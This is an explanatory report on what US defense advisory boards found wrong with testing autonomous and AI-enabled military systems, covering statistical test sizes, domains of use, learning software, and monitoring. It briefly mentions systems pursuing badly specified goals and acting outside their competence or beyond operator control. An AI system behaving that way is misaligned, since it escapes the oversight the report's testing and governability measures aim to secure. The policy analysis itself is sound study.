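# What US defense advisory studies found wrong with the testing of AI and autonomy, and what was done about it

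## What are these advisory studies, and what testing system were they judging?

Since 2012, a series of advisory boards, commissions and research centres has told the US Department of Defense that its way of testing weapons and software does not suit machines that act on their own or learn from data. (The department, or the Pentagon, has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) Test and evaluation means running a system under chosen conditions and judging from the results whether it does what it must. Writers on AI often prefer the term TEVV (test, evaluation, verification and validation), which adds checks that a system meets its specification (verification) and serves its purpose (validation).

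Autonomy and AI overlap but are different, as the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* (2019) points out. A mine is a crude autonomous weapon with no AI, while a program that sorts photographs for an analyst is AI with hardly any autonomy. The 2012 and 2016 studies were about autonomy and most of the later ones were about AI, but much of their discussion of testing concerns systems that have some of both.

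### Who wrote them, and why nobody has to obey

Two of the bodies were the Pentagon's own advisory boards. The older was the Defense Science Board. Its *DSB Charter*, in the version filed in May 2022, allowed up to 40 members, eminent people in science, technology, manufacturing and weapons buying, who were unpaid apart from travel costs. The Board took up questions from the Secretary of Defense, the Deputy Secretary or the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Typically a task force did the work, and the full Board then debated and adopted the findings. The Defense Innovation Board was smaller. Its *Charter* (2020) provided for up to 20 people who had run large companies, brought new technology into big organisations or made a name in research. In January 2026 the War Department (2026) announced the merger of the two into a Science, Technology and Innovation Board, which is also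 advisory under its own *Charter*.

Both boards were federal advisory committees, a legal category for groups of experts who advise an agency. Under their charters, the Under Secretary "may act upon" their advice but does not have to. Neither board could issue an order, pay for a test range or change a law. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) opens with a notice that its conclusions do not necessarily represent the department's official position, and the Board's 2024 report includes the same notice.

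Board members had to give their own best judgement and represented no particular point of view, but officials chose the members and wrote the questions. A 2021 Department of Defense memorandum reserved every appointment to the Secretary or the Deputy and made written terms of reference the general rule for committee work. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who sponsored both boards and supplied their support, also oversees developmental testing, so in 2024 the Defense Science Board was reporting to the official in charge of roughly half the system it had examined. Similarly, in 2016 the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics asked for the autonomy study and was also responsible for developmental testing. None of this shows that anyone softened a finding, but the people under review had a large influence on which questions were asked. Congress removed some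 of that influence for the Defense Science Board's *Test and Evaluation* (2024) by writing the request for a study into the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2022.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was outside the Pentagon. Congress created it in 2018 to advise the President and Congress, and members of Congress picked most of its fifteen commissioners. That put it closer to lawmakers, though a commission's draft becomes law only if Congress passes it. The commission closed in 2021 after its final report.

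The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine are a private, non-profit institution that assembles committees of volunteer experts to answer questions from government agencies. The Air Force commissioned their 2023 study of its own testing. Private non-profit organisations also run the federally funded research and development centres, which the government pays for long-term technical work. One of these organisations, MITRE, runs several centres. The Defense Innovation Board asked it to assess the Pentagon's testing of AI and printed the result as part of an appendix to the Board's own study in 2019. University institutes and think tanks mostly choose their own questions and have no official standing.

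### From requirement to fielding

The sequence these groups were judging is old and complicated. The appendix to the Defense Innovation Board's principles describes it in several pages of phases and milestones, and the opening paragraph still calls that account "grossly oversimplified". A simpler version is enough here.

If the Army wants a surveillance drone, it first states the need and then sets requirements, such as how far the drone must fly and how small a vehicle its camera must pick out. The programme office, the team that manages the purchase, turns these into a test and evaluation master plan. Such a plan contains the thresholds, evaluation criteria and decision points, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), where DAF stands for the Department of the Air Force. On the standard path for large weapons, a test strategy must exist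 by Milestone A, the first of three formal decisions, when the drone is still mostly a design on paper.

Developmental testing comes next, mostly after Milestone B, when the programme formally begins. It is run by or for the programme office to find and fix faults during development. The contractor tests its own product, and the armed services' test centres check components and then the whole system against the specification. Testers have to work closely with the designers so that they can send faults back to them.

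The same drone also undergoes operational testing, which federal law defines as a field test under realistic conditions to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for use in combat by "typical military users". Each service has an operational test organisation that is independent of the developer. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post created in 1983, oversees this testing and reports on it to the Secretary and to Congress. The Defense Science Board treats developmental testing as the verification in TEVV and operational testing as the validation. In 2023 the Pentagon's central list of programmes under some form of test oversight had about 270 entries.

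The production decision has two parts. Milestone C allows limited production to begin. Operational testers then put production drones, or close equivalents, through the main trial with ordinary soldiers, and the decision to build at full rate follows. A system that fails goes back a step. In the Air Force's traditional practice, as the National Academies describe it, developmental and operational testing of aircraft do not overlap, and an aircraft that fails operational testing returns to developmental testing. After fielding, a unit declares that it can use the system and later, sometimes years later, that the system can do everything its makers intended. Testing and development are then complete.

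Each handover in this chain depends on something staying the same. Requirements written years before the trial are useful only if the enemy and the mission still resemble those the requirements assumed. Developmental test results apply to production systems if the factory builds the design that passed. It is sensible for operational testers to fly a handful of drones before the Army buys hundreds, because the copies are alike. Testing can reasonably end after fielding because, apart from wear, an airframe or a radar does not change its behaviour on its own. Upgrades come in blocks, and testers can treat each block as a smaller version of a new system.

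The chain was changing while the studies came out. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board described it as existing policy and noted that the Pentagon would soon move to the Adaptive Acquisition Framework, a set of alternative paths. One path is for urgent needs, and another is for software, with automated tests and short release cycles. Large weapons still follow something close to the sequence above, and most of the criticism concerns that sequence.

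### What changes when software learns from data

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and a patient tester can read them. In machine learning, developers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a model's numerical parameters, often millions of them, until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting model contains no written rule for recognising a tank. Testers can inspect the parameters but will learn little from them, so they have to get most of their evidence by observing how the model behaves.

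That evidence is statistical. A model that recognises vehicles will get some of them wrong, and testers need many trials to measure its rates of correct identifications and false alarms. Suppose they show the model 300 images, drawn at random from the conditions in which soldiers will use it, and it makes no mistakes. A model with a true error rate of 1 percent would do this about one time in twenty (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is roughly 0.05), so the testers can claim, at 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below 1 percent. To claim less than one error in a thousand, they need about 3,000 images without a mistake. Live trials with real aircraft rarely provide that many cases, which is why there is interest in modelling and simulation. These use computer models of a system and its surroundings, so testers can run far more cases than any test range allows.

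That calculation depends mainly on the assumption that the test cases are "drawn at random from the conditions in which soldiers will use it". For example, a hypothetical recogniser that is right 95 percent of the time over desert and 60 percent over snow would score 91.5 percent on a test set that is nine-tenths desert and one-tenth snow. The same software would score 77.5 percent in a place with equal parts of each. The National Academies treat it as certain that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways nobody anticipated. The Defense Science Board notes that a change in the sensor that feeds the model can be enough to cause this, even if the enemy and the weather stay the same. A test score is therefore meaningful only within a domain of use, which is the set of tasks and conditions for which the system is meant and in which testers claim that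 their results hold.

The usual remedy is to collect data from the new conditions and retrain the model. The effects of retraining are harder to contain than those of an ordinary software fix, because it can shift many parameters at once. A model that has improved over snow may have got worse over desert, so testers have to check the new version under the old conditions as well as the new. The previous version's record of no errors on 300 images is some reason for optimism about the new version, but the 1 percent bound does not automatically apply to it. Testing therefore has to start early in development and continue after fielding, with each change to the system, which is called lifecycle testing.

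All this applies to models that do not learn in use. Developers train such a model, fix its parameters and field it; the Defense Innovation Board calls it "frozen". The software does not change until developers retrain it, so testers have a fixed version to test, even if the world around it changes. A system that keeps learning in the field has no fixed version, because its behaviour next week depends on what it meets this week. The two are easy to confuse because people call both "learning systems".

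How often a model has to change depends on its job, as examples in the Defense Science Board's 2024 report show. A model that recognises major combat vehicles may seldom need an update, because tanks and sensors change slowly, and the Board thought existing testing broadly adequate for it. A device that suppresses roadside bombs may need a new version within days or hours, because the adversary adapts. An electronic warfare system that responds to the other side's signals may have to adapt in real time, faster than a person can react. The first two can stay unchanged between updates, so the difficulty for testers is working fast enough. Testers cannot examine every behaviour of the third in advance, so they have to ask what limits it will stay within as it changes.

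### Three levels of adoption

Nobody has to follow this advice, so the sections that follow grade recommendations on three levels according to how far each one got. At the first level, a statute, directive or instruction requires what was recommended. At the second, the recommendation has money and staff, such as an office with a budget and testers who understand machine learning. At the third, programmes carry it out, for example by putting a particular drone through the kind of test the advisers recommended.

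The first level can come quickly. In an early case from the Defense Science Board's history, the Board studied the Pentagon's scientific advisory bodies around 1960, and the department put the report into effect in April 1961 with a directive that was the Board's own charter. The levels need not come in order. In 2019 MITRE found that US Special Operations Command was already trying out short loops between developers and operators, although MITRE thought the department at large lacked the infrastructure and processes to test AI.

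Less evidence is public at each successive level. Laws and most directives are public, and budgets are public in part, but what happened in one programme's tests is often recorded only in documents that outsiders never see. A lack of public evidence at the third level is therefore a weaker sign of failure than a missing directive at the first.

The main studies, in order of date:

- 2012: Defense Science Board, on the role of autonomy in the department's systems.
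- June 2016: Defense Science Board, *Summer Study on Autonomy*, which rests on information gathered up to August 2015.
- 2019: Defense Innovation Board, a report on buying software and, in October, *AI Principles*, with MITRE's assessment in its appendix.
- 2020: Defense Innovation Board, further advice on testing AI.
- March 2021: National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, final report.
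- 2023: National Academies, on the testing of AI in the Air Force.
- August 2024: Defense Science Board, on testing of every kind, with AI as one of three emerging technologies beside hypersonic and directed-energy weapons.
- Up to 2026: reports from federally funded and independent research centres.

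## What did the Defense Science Board conclude in 2012 and 2016?

By 2012 American forces had used drones and bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan for years. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) reported that none of the autonomous systems among them had formally completed operational testing before going to the field. Commanders needed the machines urgently, so the services shipped prototypes, and troops often first learned to use them in combat. The Board's task force therefore had almost no record of how autonomous systems did in formal tests, and its criticism of testing was mostly a prediction about what would go wrong once the wars wound down and new systems had to go through the ordinary process.

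### Scripted tests for machines without a script

The Pentagon had asked the task force how to use autonomy more aggressively, and only a few pages of its report covered testing. According to the report, testers at the time repeated a test, measured the response and compared it with a written specification. For software, they tried to run every path and check every requirement. The task force expected these methods to fail for software that reacts to its surroundings and chooses its own way to a goal.

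A scout drone that finds a storm on its planned route could reasonably go around it, wait or turn back. A tester who expected only one of these responses would count the other two as failures. The task force wanted testers to check whether the system achieved its mission within its limits, and to collect enough data to judge whether its decisions made sense.

Safety officers at test ranges usually confined an unmanned vehicle to an area based on its scripted path. If the vehicle left the path, they often aborted the test, and in many cases the termination system damaged or destroyed the vehicle. But an autonomous vehicle may leave the path because it is working properly. Ranges had a more flexible method for long-range missiles, in which they calculated the risk to the public, range workers and valuable equipment. That calculation requires a good model of how the missile moves and fails.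 Nobody could model autonomous behaviour that well, so the ranges could make little use of the method for autonomous systems.

The Defense Science Board therefore gave high priority to better models, which would let testers predict what a system would decide and how uncertain that prediction was. The task force pointed to IBM's Watson, which had competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and gave its best answer along with its basis and a confidence level. The comparison is imperfect because Watson reported confidence in its own answers, while a tester needs well-founded confidence about what somebody else's software will do in conditions it has never encountered. The task force also wanted instruments inside the vehicle, position measurements that work without GPS, and testers with skills in robotics and AI.

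All this advice went to the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, but its strength varies between parts of the report. The covering memorandum recommends that he create new developmental and operational test techniques for autonomy. The executive summary recommends that he set up a research programme to create the technology for those techniques. The chapter on testing recommends only that he review existing programmes, including those of the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges and facilities.

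The research topics hardly change between the versions. They include defining test cases when nobody can list all the conditions or the right responses, measuring whether users trust a system, and showing users the basis for its decisions. Elsewhere in the report, the task force noted that no tools existed to predict whether a swarm of simple machines would behave as intended, or what it would do if its environment changed radically.

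### Trust as the main barrier

In 2012 the task force attributed unpredictability mainly to complicated surroundings. In the 2016 study, much more of the Board's concern was about software that changes with experience. That study was requested in November 2014, and its panel included people from Amazon, Google, IBM and Boeing as well as retired officers and heads of defense laboratories. Michael Gilmore, then the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, briefed the panel in July 2015.

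The Defense Science Board concluded that the Pentagon had to adopt autonomy faster and that the main difficulty was trust. It distinguished trust, which is people's willingness to rely on a system, from trustworthiness, which is the system's competence and reliability at its intended missions. The two should match, because otherwise commanders will send a system on missions where it fails or leave a useful one unused.

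Many of the obstacles come from design. A machine may have different sensors from its human teammates and reason differently. It may not detect that it has left the conditions it was built for. Its operators may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, stop it, or reconstruct why it acted. People and machine may also be pursuing different goals. The Board's example was a series of airliner accidents in the 1990s, in which the crew might be trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was directing the plane to abandon the landing and climb.

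One barrier on the list directly concerns testing. Systems that learn "will outgrow their initial verification and validation", so a certificate issued before fielding gradually loses its meaning. The Board wanted designers and testers to establish a system's trustworthiness before fielding, and the system to give people a way to check during use whether it is still within its "envelope of competence", which is close to what testers call a domain of use. For a learning system, the Board suggested a training history that teammates could read much like a soldier's service record. It also wanted people and machines to rehearse missions together.

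The Board explained that companies face fewer difficulties with autonomy than the military does. A warehouse owner can arrange the building to suit the robots and leave the hard cases to people, and few customers try to defeat the robots. Soldiers often have to take the environment as they find it, against an enemy who is looking for the machine's weaknesses. The Board therefore wanted red teams, independent groups that attack a system as an adversary would, to work on each system from the first concept through to operations. It also wanted testing and simulation to continue throughout that period, and developmental and operational testing to stop being separate stages of acquisition.

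### What the 2016 study found wrong with testing

The Board reasoned that people watch most weapons continuously and correct them when they go wrong, but an autonomous system may spend long periods out of contact. It therefore has to behave reliably across the full range of inputs it was designed to handle. The Board said that checking the response to every possible input "will exceed the capability of conventional testing." It proposed simulating thousands of cases, measuring performance statistically against the required standard, and then running live tests at the extremes to see whether the simulation matches reality.

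The Board's second complaint was that current methods were "inadequate" for testing software that learns and adapts. It said that such software has no single known correct answer and cannot be tested exhaustively, so testers should evaluate it routinely as it changes. This conflates several difficulties that apply to different systems. Almost no software of any size can be tested exhaustively, whether or not it learns. Continual change is a problem only for systems that keep learning in use. Whether a task has a single known correct answer has little to do with learning. A planning program that never learns can still produce several good plans for one problem, while a program that keeps learning to recognise tanks can be checked against known answers, because each photograph either contains a tank or does not.

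Groups of machines raise a further problem even if none of them learns. Machines that respond individually to similar stimuli may together produce coordinated behaviour that is not present in any one of them, which engineers call emergent behaviour. Testers have to establish that the desired coordination will occur and that an enemy cannot provoke harmful coordination. Thousands of successful flights by one drone do little to establish either. The Board asked for research, as the task force had in 2012, and did not claim to know of a method that testers could already use.

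The Board also blamed the way testing was organised. Commercial developers release a core function, watch people use it, and then add to it in small tested steps. The Board thought the Pentagon's strong separation of developmental from operational testing conflicted with this approach. Operators, who expected weapons to work as delivered, would also have to spend time adapting the software to their own missions.

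Finally, some programmes build a model early to compare design options but don't update it when the design changes, so the simulation results no longer match the system. The Board discusses this only briefly, but the problem is more serious than that suggests, because simulation was its main remedy for having too many inputs to test. The Board wanted the Pentagon to hold the full sources of the models and data, and programmes to maintain the models throughout the life of the system.

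The Board's pages on testing have no footnotes and do not name the programmes with stale models. They give a few examples of practice, such as Israel Aerospace Industries using a simulator called Gazebo to run large numbers of digital experiments. Anyone can check the claim about inputs with arithmetic, but readers cannot check the claims about how Pentagon programmes behaved. The panel and its briefers had plenty of experience, which gives those claims some weight.

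### How many tests are enough?

Suppose ten conditions, such as light, rain, dust, slope and jamming, describe the surroundings of a hypothetical ground vehicle, and each has five settings. That gives 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At ten live trials a day, a test range would need nearly 2,700 years to try each one once. A simulator running one case per second would need 113 days, and a hundred such simulators would need a little over a day. So far, the Board's preference for simulation looks sensible.

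But the Board also observed that a learning system's behaviour depends on the order in which it encounters things. If it depends on a sequence of just two combinations, there are 9,765,625 squared, or about 95 trillion, cases to test. The hundred simulators would need some 30,000 years, and faster computers will not make exhaustive testing practical when the number of cases grows this quickly.

Testers do not have to try everything, though. They can draw cases at random from realistic use, as with the 300 images of vehicles earlier. To show at 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, they need n independent runs without a failure, where:

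0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

That requires 2,995 runs without a failure. If the plan allows one failure, it requires about 4,740 runs. Neither figure depends on how many combinations exist, so the size of the input space is a weaker objection to testing than it first appears.

However, the result is only an average over the conditions in the sample. If a combination of conditions occurs on one mission in 10,000 and always makes the vehicle fail, there is a 74 percent chance that 2,995 random runs will not include it. The vehicle could then pass the test legitimately, since its overall failure rate may well be below 1 in 1,000. This may be acceptable for a delivery robot, but it is much less acceptable if the rare failure is an attack on friendly troops, or if an enemy can discover the combination and produce it on purpose. Such an enemy also makes "realistic use"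 harder to define, because the enemy partly determines the conditions.

As with the images, the runs test only one version of the software. A developer who retrains every month would need 2,995 new runs each month, unless they could justify reusing the old ones, such as with evidence that the new version behaves the same on the old cases and that the changes affect only a known part of its domain.

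Testing cannot establish very low failure rates, even for software that stays the same. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because they would require far too much testing. For a target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, the usual order of magnitude in civil aviation, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure by the same formula. That is roughly 340,000 years on one test rig, or 340 years on a thousand. Butler and Finelli also found that models that extrapolate from a falling rate of faults during development do not remove the need for excessive testing. They did not think that writing several separate versions of a program solves the problem either, since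 that approach depends on the versions failing independently.

Numerical testing is still useful. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, called the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest", which leaves room for claims such as 1 in 1,000. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, written at Britain's defence science laboratory, showed that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably impractical in many others. The limit applies to software in general and was well known long before the Board wrote. Autonomy changes how much people need from the tests. A modest claim about the software may be enough when an operator can step in, but the same claim has to cover more of the risk when there is no operator.

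### Who was supposed to do what

The Board's 2016 report has 26 numbered recommendations. Four of them deal with how the Pentagon should develop, model and test autonomous systems:

| No. | Addressee | What the addressee should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Require software that developers can upgrade in steps without retesting the whole system; early decisions about modules; money for data, simulation and testing from the start; red teams at every stage |
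| 3 | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, with the Office of Developmental Test and Evaluation | Establish a new way of testing software that learns and adapts, using commercial practice and experiments |
| 4 | "The DoD test and evaluation community" | Establish lifecycle testing for autonomous systems, with standards for continuous verification and validation, growing datasets, and cyberattack and electronic warfare in the test conditions |
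| 5 | Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Require one consistent modelling and simulation strategy for the whole life of a system, from design to training and operations |

Recommendation 4 is the broadest of these, and no one is responsible for carrying it out. The "community" includes the Director's office, the developmental testing office, the services' test organisations and the ranges. No single official is in charge of them all, so each could agree with the recommendation and wait for another to start. The Defense Science Board (2024) was still recommending a move to continuous testing.

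None of the four has a budget or a deadline. By contrast, the Board asked a named office of the Air Force Research Laboratory to build software that would produce a new air attack plan within an hour, put the cost at $25 million a year, and wanted tests every 18 to 24 months. Yet the Board said that changing how the department works was far more important and urgent than any single programme. An institutional reform is harder to price than a software project, but an official who received both would have found the software project much easier to act on.

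Recommendation 1 also carries a risk. Upgrading one module without retesting everything saves a great deal of time, but it assumes that the modules affect each other only in ways the designers have defined, which is a strong assumption for learned components. For example, a new recogniser may find more vehicles than the old one but also raise more false alarms, and a planner that worked well with the old recogniser may then send patrols to the wrong places. Testers who check only the recogniser will miss the planner's errors.

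### Testing software that keeps changing

For Recommendation 3, the Board suggested starting with military logistics. When a unit orders spare parts, several depots may hold them and several delivery plans may be acceptable. Some plans are better than others because they pack pallets well, deliver sooner or use scarce transport sensibly. Experienced logisticians can judge how good a plan is by looking at it alongside the stock and the order. Testers can therefore score a plan even though there is no single correct answer, and a score is often enough for testing.

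The Board's testbed would work roughly as follows:

1. Developers deliver a core function, such as filling orders from available stock, as soon as it is ready.
2. Operators start using it early and tell the developers what is wrong, especially with the interface, since they have to understand what the software is doing and sometimes guide it.
3. A simulated environment gives the software many scenarios, including ones in which people make mistakes, and evaluates each plan.
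4. The environment records accuracy and quality over time, so testers can see whether the software is improving or getting worse.
5. Developers add functions in later releases, for example sending supplies before anyone orders them because bad weather is due in a week. Each release gets its own tests.
6. If users find the new behaviour unacceptable, the developers go back to the previous version.

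In the early stages, testers could still use ordinary regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. As the software adapts and gains functions, the simulated environment has to model more of logistics to test it. The testbed therefore needs continuing development and funding.

After a successful demonstration, the Board expected testers to apply the lessons to harder uses. That expectation is the weakest part of the plan. Logistics suits the method because quality is easy to score and because going back to the previous version usually undoes most of the harm. When a weapon picks the wrong target, going back to the previous version doesn't undo the harm, and it may take an investigation to establish what the right choice was. The Pentagon could have learned a lot from the testbed about frequent releases, version control and automatic scoring, but it would have learned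 much less about how to judge decisions in combat.

The Board also proposed adding a second processor. In a conventional system, a control processor feeds the displays and directs what the system does. Some systems, including the Navy's Aegis combat system, also had what the Board called an on-line processor. Operators can run a new function on this second processor and see its effect before anyone adds it to the main system. The second processor can also check whether commands are valid, support mission rehearsals, and record inputs and decisions for later analysis, like an aircraft's black box.

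Software engineers often call the general method shadow testing. Its advantage is that the test cases come from real operations. If a ship's system makes 50 relevant decisions a day, a new version could be tested on 2,995 real cases in about sixty days without controlling anything. These cases would be less independent than the formula requires, because many would come from the same ship in the same waters. Because the new version does not act, nobody learns how an enemy or the crew would have responded if it had.

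A robot could also protect itself by carrying a simulator. Before executing a sequence of commands, it would simulate them and check the predicted result against a set of rules, which might catch malicious commands as well as mistakes. This moves some of the checking from the test range to the moment of use, when the system faces only one situation instead of ten million. The check depends on the quality of the rules and the simulator, so a programme that doesn't keep its models up to date would weaken this safeguard too.

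### Objections to the 2016 study

The Board wanted the Pentagon to field autonomy faster, but said in the same report that the methods for testing software that learns were inadequate. Selinger (2016), in *Defense Science Board Calls For Faster Adoption Of Autonomy*, led with the call for faster adoption. The Fiscal Times, in *Pentagon Scientists Worry the US Is Losing the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race*, reported both positions and asked when, if ever, it would be safe to put a learning system in charge of a howitzer.

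Nothing in the Board's recommendations made fielding wait until test methods had caught up. I think this was only partly defensible. Developing test methods for autonomous systems does require some autonomous systems to test, and the Board meant its demonstration projects, which were fairly small, to serve as pilots for the wider reforms, including those in testing. It also wanted a committee of senior officials to oversee both fielding and the work on trust.

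The Board argued that the main measure of performance should be the time from concept to first fielding. One of the projects was an experiment with a minefield of lethal autonomous undersea vehicles.

The Federation of American Scientists made a second complaint in *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”*, that the Board had not considered catastrophic failure in any depth. This is broadly fair. The Board mentioned "high-regret" outcomes several times and called for red teams to look for them, but it gave no way to estimate their likelihood or decide how much risk was too much. The Federation did quote the Board's partial answer, that people or machines must be able to tell when a system has left its envelope of competence and take appropriate action.

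Butler and Finelli's result strengthens that answer. If no feasible amount of testing can show that a catastrophe is sufficiently rare, it makes sense to limit what the system can do and to give people a way to stop it. But the Board expected autonomous systems to lose contact with their operators at times. Safety would then depend on the on-board checks, and the Board did not explain how testers would establish that those checks were reliable enough.

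Pentagon policy at the time already let programmes plan developmental and operational testing together and share the data, so one could also object that the separation the Board criticised was a habit rather than a rule. But programmes did not necessarily combine the tests just because they were allowed to, and in 2023 the National Academies still described separate phases as the Air Force's traditional practice for aircraft. Combined testing was also usually a way to save time on a single path towards fielding, whereas the Board wanted a loop that continued after fielding.

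The Board's case would have been stronger if it had named the rule, contract term or incentive that kept the phases apart. It also said little about why operational testers are independent, which is that people who help to build a system may judge it too leniently. A programme could let operational testers watch from the beginning, share all the data with them and still leave the final judgement to them, but the Board did not work out such an arrangement.

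## What did the Defense Innovation Board find in 2019 and 2020?

The Defense Innovation Board addressed testing as part of its work on AI ethics. Pentagon leaders had asked it for principles to guide the design, development and use of AI, in combat and elsewhere. Over 15 months the board consulted more than 100 experts, including human rights lawyers, arms control activists and retired four-star generals, and collected almost 200 pages of public comments. It also tried out the principles in a classified red-team session and a table-top exercise.

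The Defense Innovation Board's argument about engineering connects ethics with testing. People put up bridges and buildings long before civil engineering was a formal discipline, and many accidents resulted. The Board said that engineers developed an ethical culture by treating technical excellence as an obligation, and that AI had not yet reached that stage. On this view, an official who fields an AI system on weak evidence may be acting unethically even if the system's purpose is good. The Board's example of the right culture was the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had operated safely for more than 6,900 reactor-years.

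The Board proposed that the Pentagon's use of AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the "reliable" principle, every system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use", and testing should cover its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life.

The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that the board approved the principles unanimously on 31 October, after a debate mainly about the "off switch question". The Pentagon adopted them in 2020 with some rewording.

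### Why ordinary tests would fall short

The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document begins its discussion of reliability with the domain of use. For a truck, this is easy to write down as paved roads, a maximum load and a range of temperatures. The Board thought it could be "incredibly difficult" for some machine learning systems. It did not explain why, but an image recogniser shows the problem. Its makers can write "armoured vehicles in daylight, over desert or snow", but the model responds to pixels. A low sun, a dirty lens or a new kind of camouflage net may take it outside the conditions in which its test results hold, and the user could not tell this from the written description. If the system keeps learning in use, those conditions also change.

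Like the Defense Science Board in 2016, the Board treated several different difficulties as one. It concluded that traditional techniques were insufficient for systems that are nondeterministic, nonlinear, high-dimensional, probabilistic and continually learning. An image recogniser that no longer learns is also nonlinear and high-dimensional, but testers at least have a fixed version to examine.

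The Board wanted systems that keep learning while in use to be verified at run time, on board the machine. Under its "traceable" principle, it suggested software that automatically gives the system hypothetical cases, checks the answers for bias, brittleness or signs that conditions have shifted, and keeps the results as a history of the system's behavior. The Board added that run-time verification might have substantial policy implications for systems that require weapons reviews. It did not spell them out, but an obvious one is that the system would have changed since reviewers approved it.

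Freezing the model removes that difficulty, and the Defense Innovation Board accepted that some verification of frozen models is possible. It still wanted new techniques, partly because units in the field may want to add new data to an existing model and quickly produce a replacement. Without automatic checks on the data, the choice of model and its parameters, errors could build up across applications. Suppose analysts at a forward base hurriedly label 2,000 images and mark a hundred civilian lorries as missile launchers. The retrained model will learn the mistake. If testers draw their test images from the same batch, the model will score well for repeating it, and any team that reuses the data will inherit the error.

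Some predictions may have no ground truth, meaning no correct answer to compare them with. The Board's example was decision aids that continually receive new data. Suppose a tool predicts an ambush on a road, the commander reroutes the convoy, and no ambush happens. Nobody knows whether the prediction was wrong or the enemy left because no convoy came. Testers could check many predictions together by seeing whether ambushes occurred on about a tenth of the roads the tool rated at 10 percent risk. But convoys mostly use the roads the tool rates as safe, so there would be little evidence about the ones it rates as dangerous. The Board called for specific, objective measures of performance but did not propose any. It also warned about systems that settle on a poor solution or pursue a badly specified goal.

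The Board said little about how testing was organised. It thought existing ranges "may be insufficient, aging, or inadequate", but did not identify any of the 23 components it counted in the department's main network of ranges and test facilities as falling short. It also wanted a more flexible test and evaluation master plan, along the lines of DevOps, the commercial practice of developing and operating software together and releasing small changes often. Testing would then continue throughout a system's life, and the Board conceded that this could make the cost of keeping some systems in service hard to estimate.

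### Systems that feed each other

Many Pentagon projects layer AI systems, so that one system's output is another's input. The Defense Innovation Board wanted testers to examine the combined system, including what happens when one part fails. But it conceded that this "may in fact be impossible", because there are too many possible states to test, model or simulate.

Good test results for each part of a system still leave the accuracy of the whole uncertain. Suppose a recogniser, a tracker and a planner each get 95 percent of cases right, and an error in any of them spoils the result. If their errors are independent, the chain is right 0.95³ of the time, or about 86 percent. If they all fail on the same cases, such as those in fog, it could be right 95 percent of the time, and if they never fail together, 85 percent. Those bounds hold only if each part stays 95 percent accurate on the inputs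 it gets from the others, and testing the planner with clean data does not show that it will.

This concession is hard to reconcile with a principle that requires testing and assurance for every system. The Board fell back on its "governable" principle, which says designers should isolate failures and make systems safe to interrupt. For high-risk uses of immature technology, designers should also enable systems to detect when they have left their domain of use, so that they could then ask a person for guidance or stop. This is sensible, but testers would still have to show that the detection works. The Defense Science Board had left the same gap in 2016 when it relied on on-board checks.

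The Board wanted the rigour of testing to depend on the risk. If no one's life, well-being or property is at risk, it wrote, "perhaps less or even no assurance is required". Where lives are at stake, it wanted more assurance, with greater use of simulation, adaptive red teams, and test designs in which early results determine what to test next. It also wanted developers to write down their assumptions about the environment, sensors, data and algorithm, since these may interact in unexpected ways.

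The four pages cite research papers, a briefing on emerging technologies and other advisory studies. They contain no test results from Pentagon programmes, so they explain well why trouble is likely but give little evidence of how much trouble there already was.

### The four recommendations on testing

The Defense Innovation Board made twelve recommendations to support the principles. Four of them bear directly on testing:

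| No. | Addressee | What the addressee should do |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Invest in research that makes AI systems more reproducible |
| 7 | Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | Explore how to design benchmarks for the performance of AI systems, including comparisons with people |
| 8 | Office of Developmental Test and Evaluation, as leader for the department | Use or improve existing test procedures and, where necessary, create new infrastructure for AI |
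| 9 | Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, set up to speed the Pentagon's adoption of AI | Sort the department's uses of AI by ethical, safety and legal risk |

Reproducibility (Recommendation 6) means another team can repeat the work and get the same result. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters, so two runs on the same data can produce models with similar scores that fail on different images. If developers cannot reproduce a model, testers will struggle to tell whether a change in its behaviour came from the new data or from chance. The Board hoped the research would also help people understand how complicated models reach their conclusions.

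Comparisons with people (Recommendation 7) give testers a reasonable standard when perfection isn't possible. Average error rates can mislead, though. An analyst and a recogniser might each miss 5 percent of vehicles, but the analyst's misses could be scattered at random while the recogniser misses every vehicle under a certain kind of net. An enemy could exploit the recogniser's errors much more easily.

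Recommendation 8 is the broadest of the four. It named one office to lead, which was an improvement on 2016, when the Defense Science Board addressed its equivalent recommendation to the whole "test and evaluation community". But that office handles developmental testing, and none of the twelve recommendations is addressed to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which is odd for a principle that covers a system's entire life. The phrase "where necessary" also let the Pentagon decide how much new infrastructure it needed. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on developmental testing, later covered the same subject.

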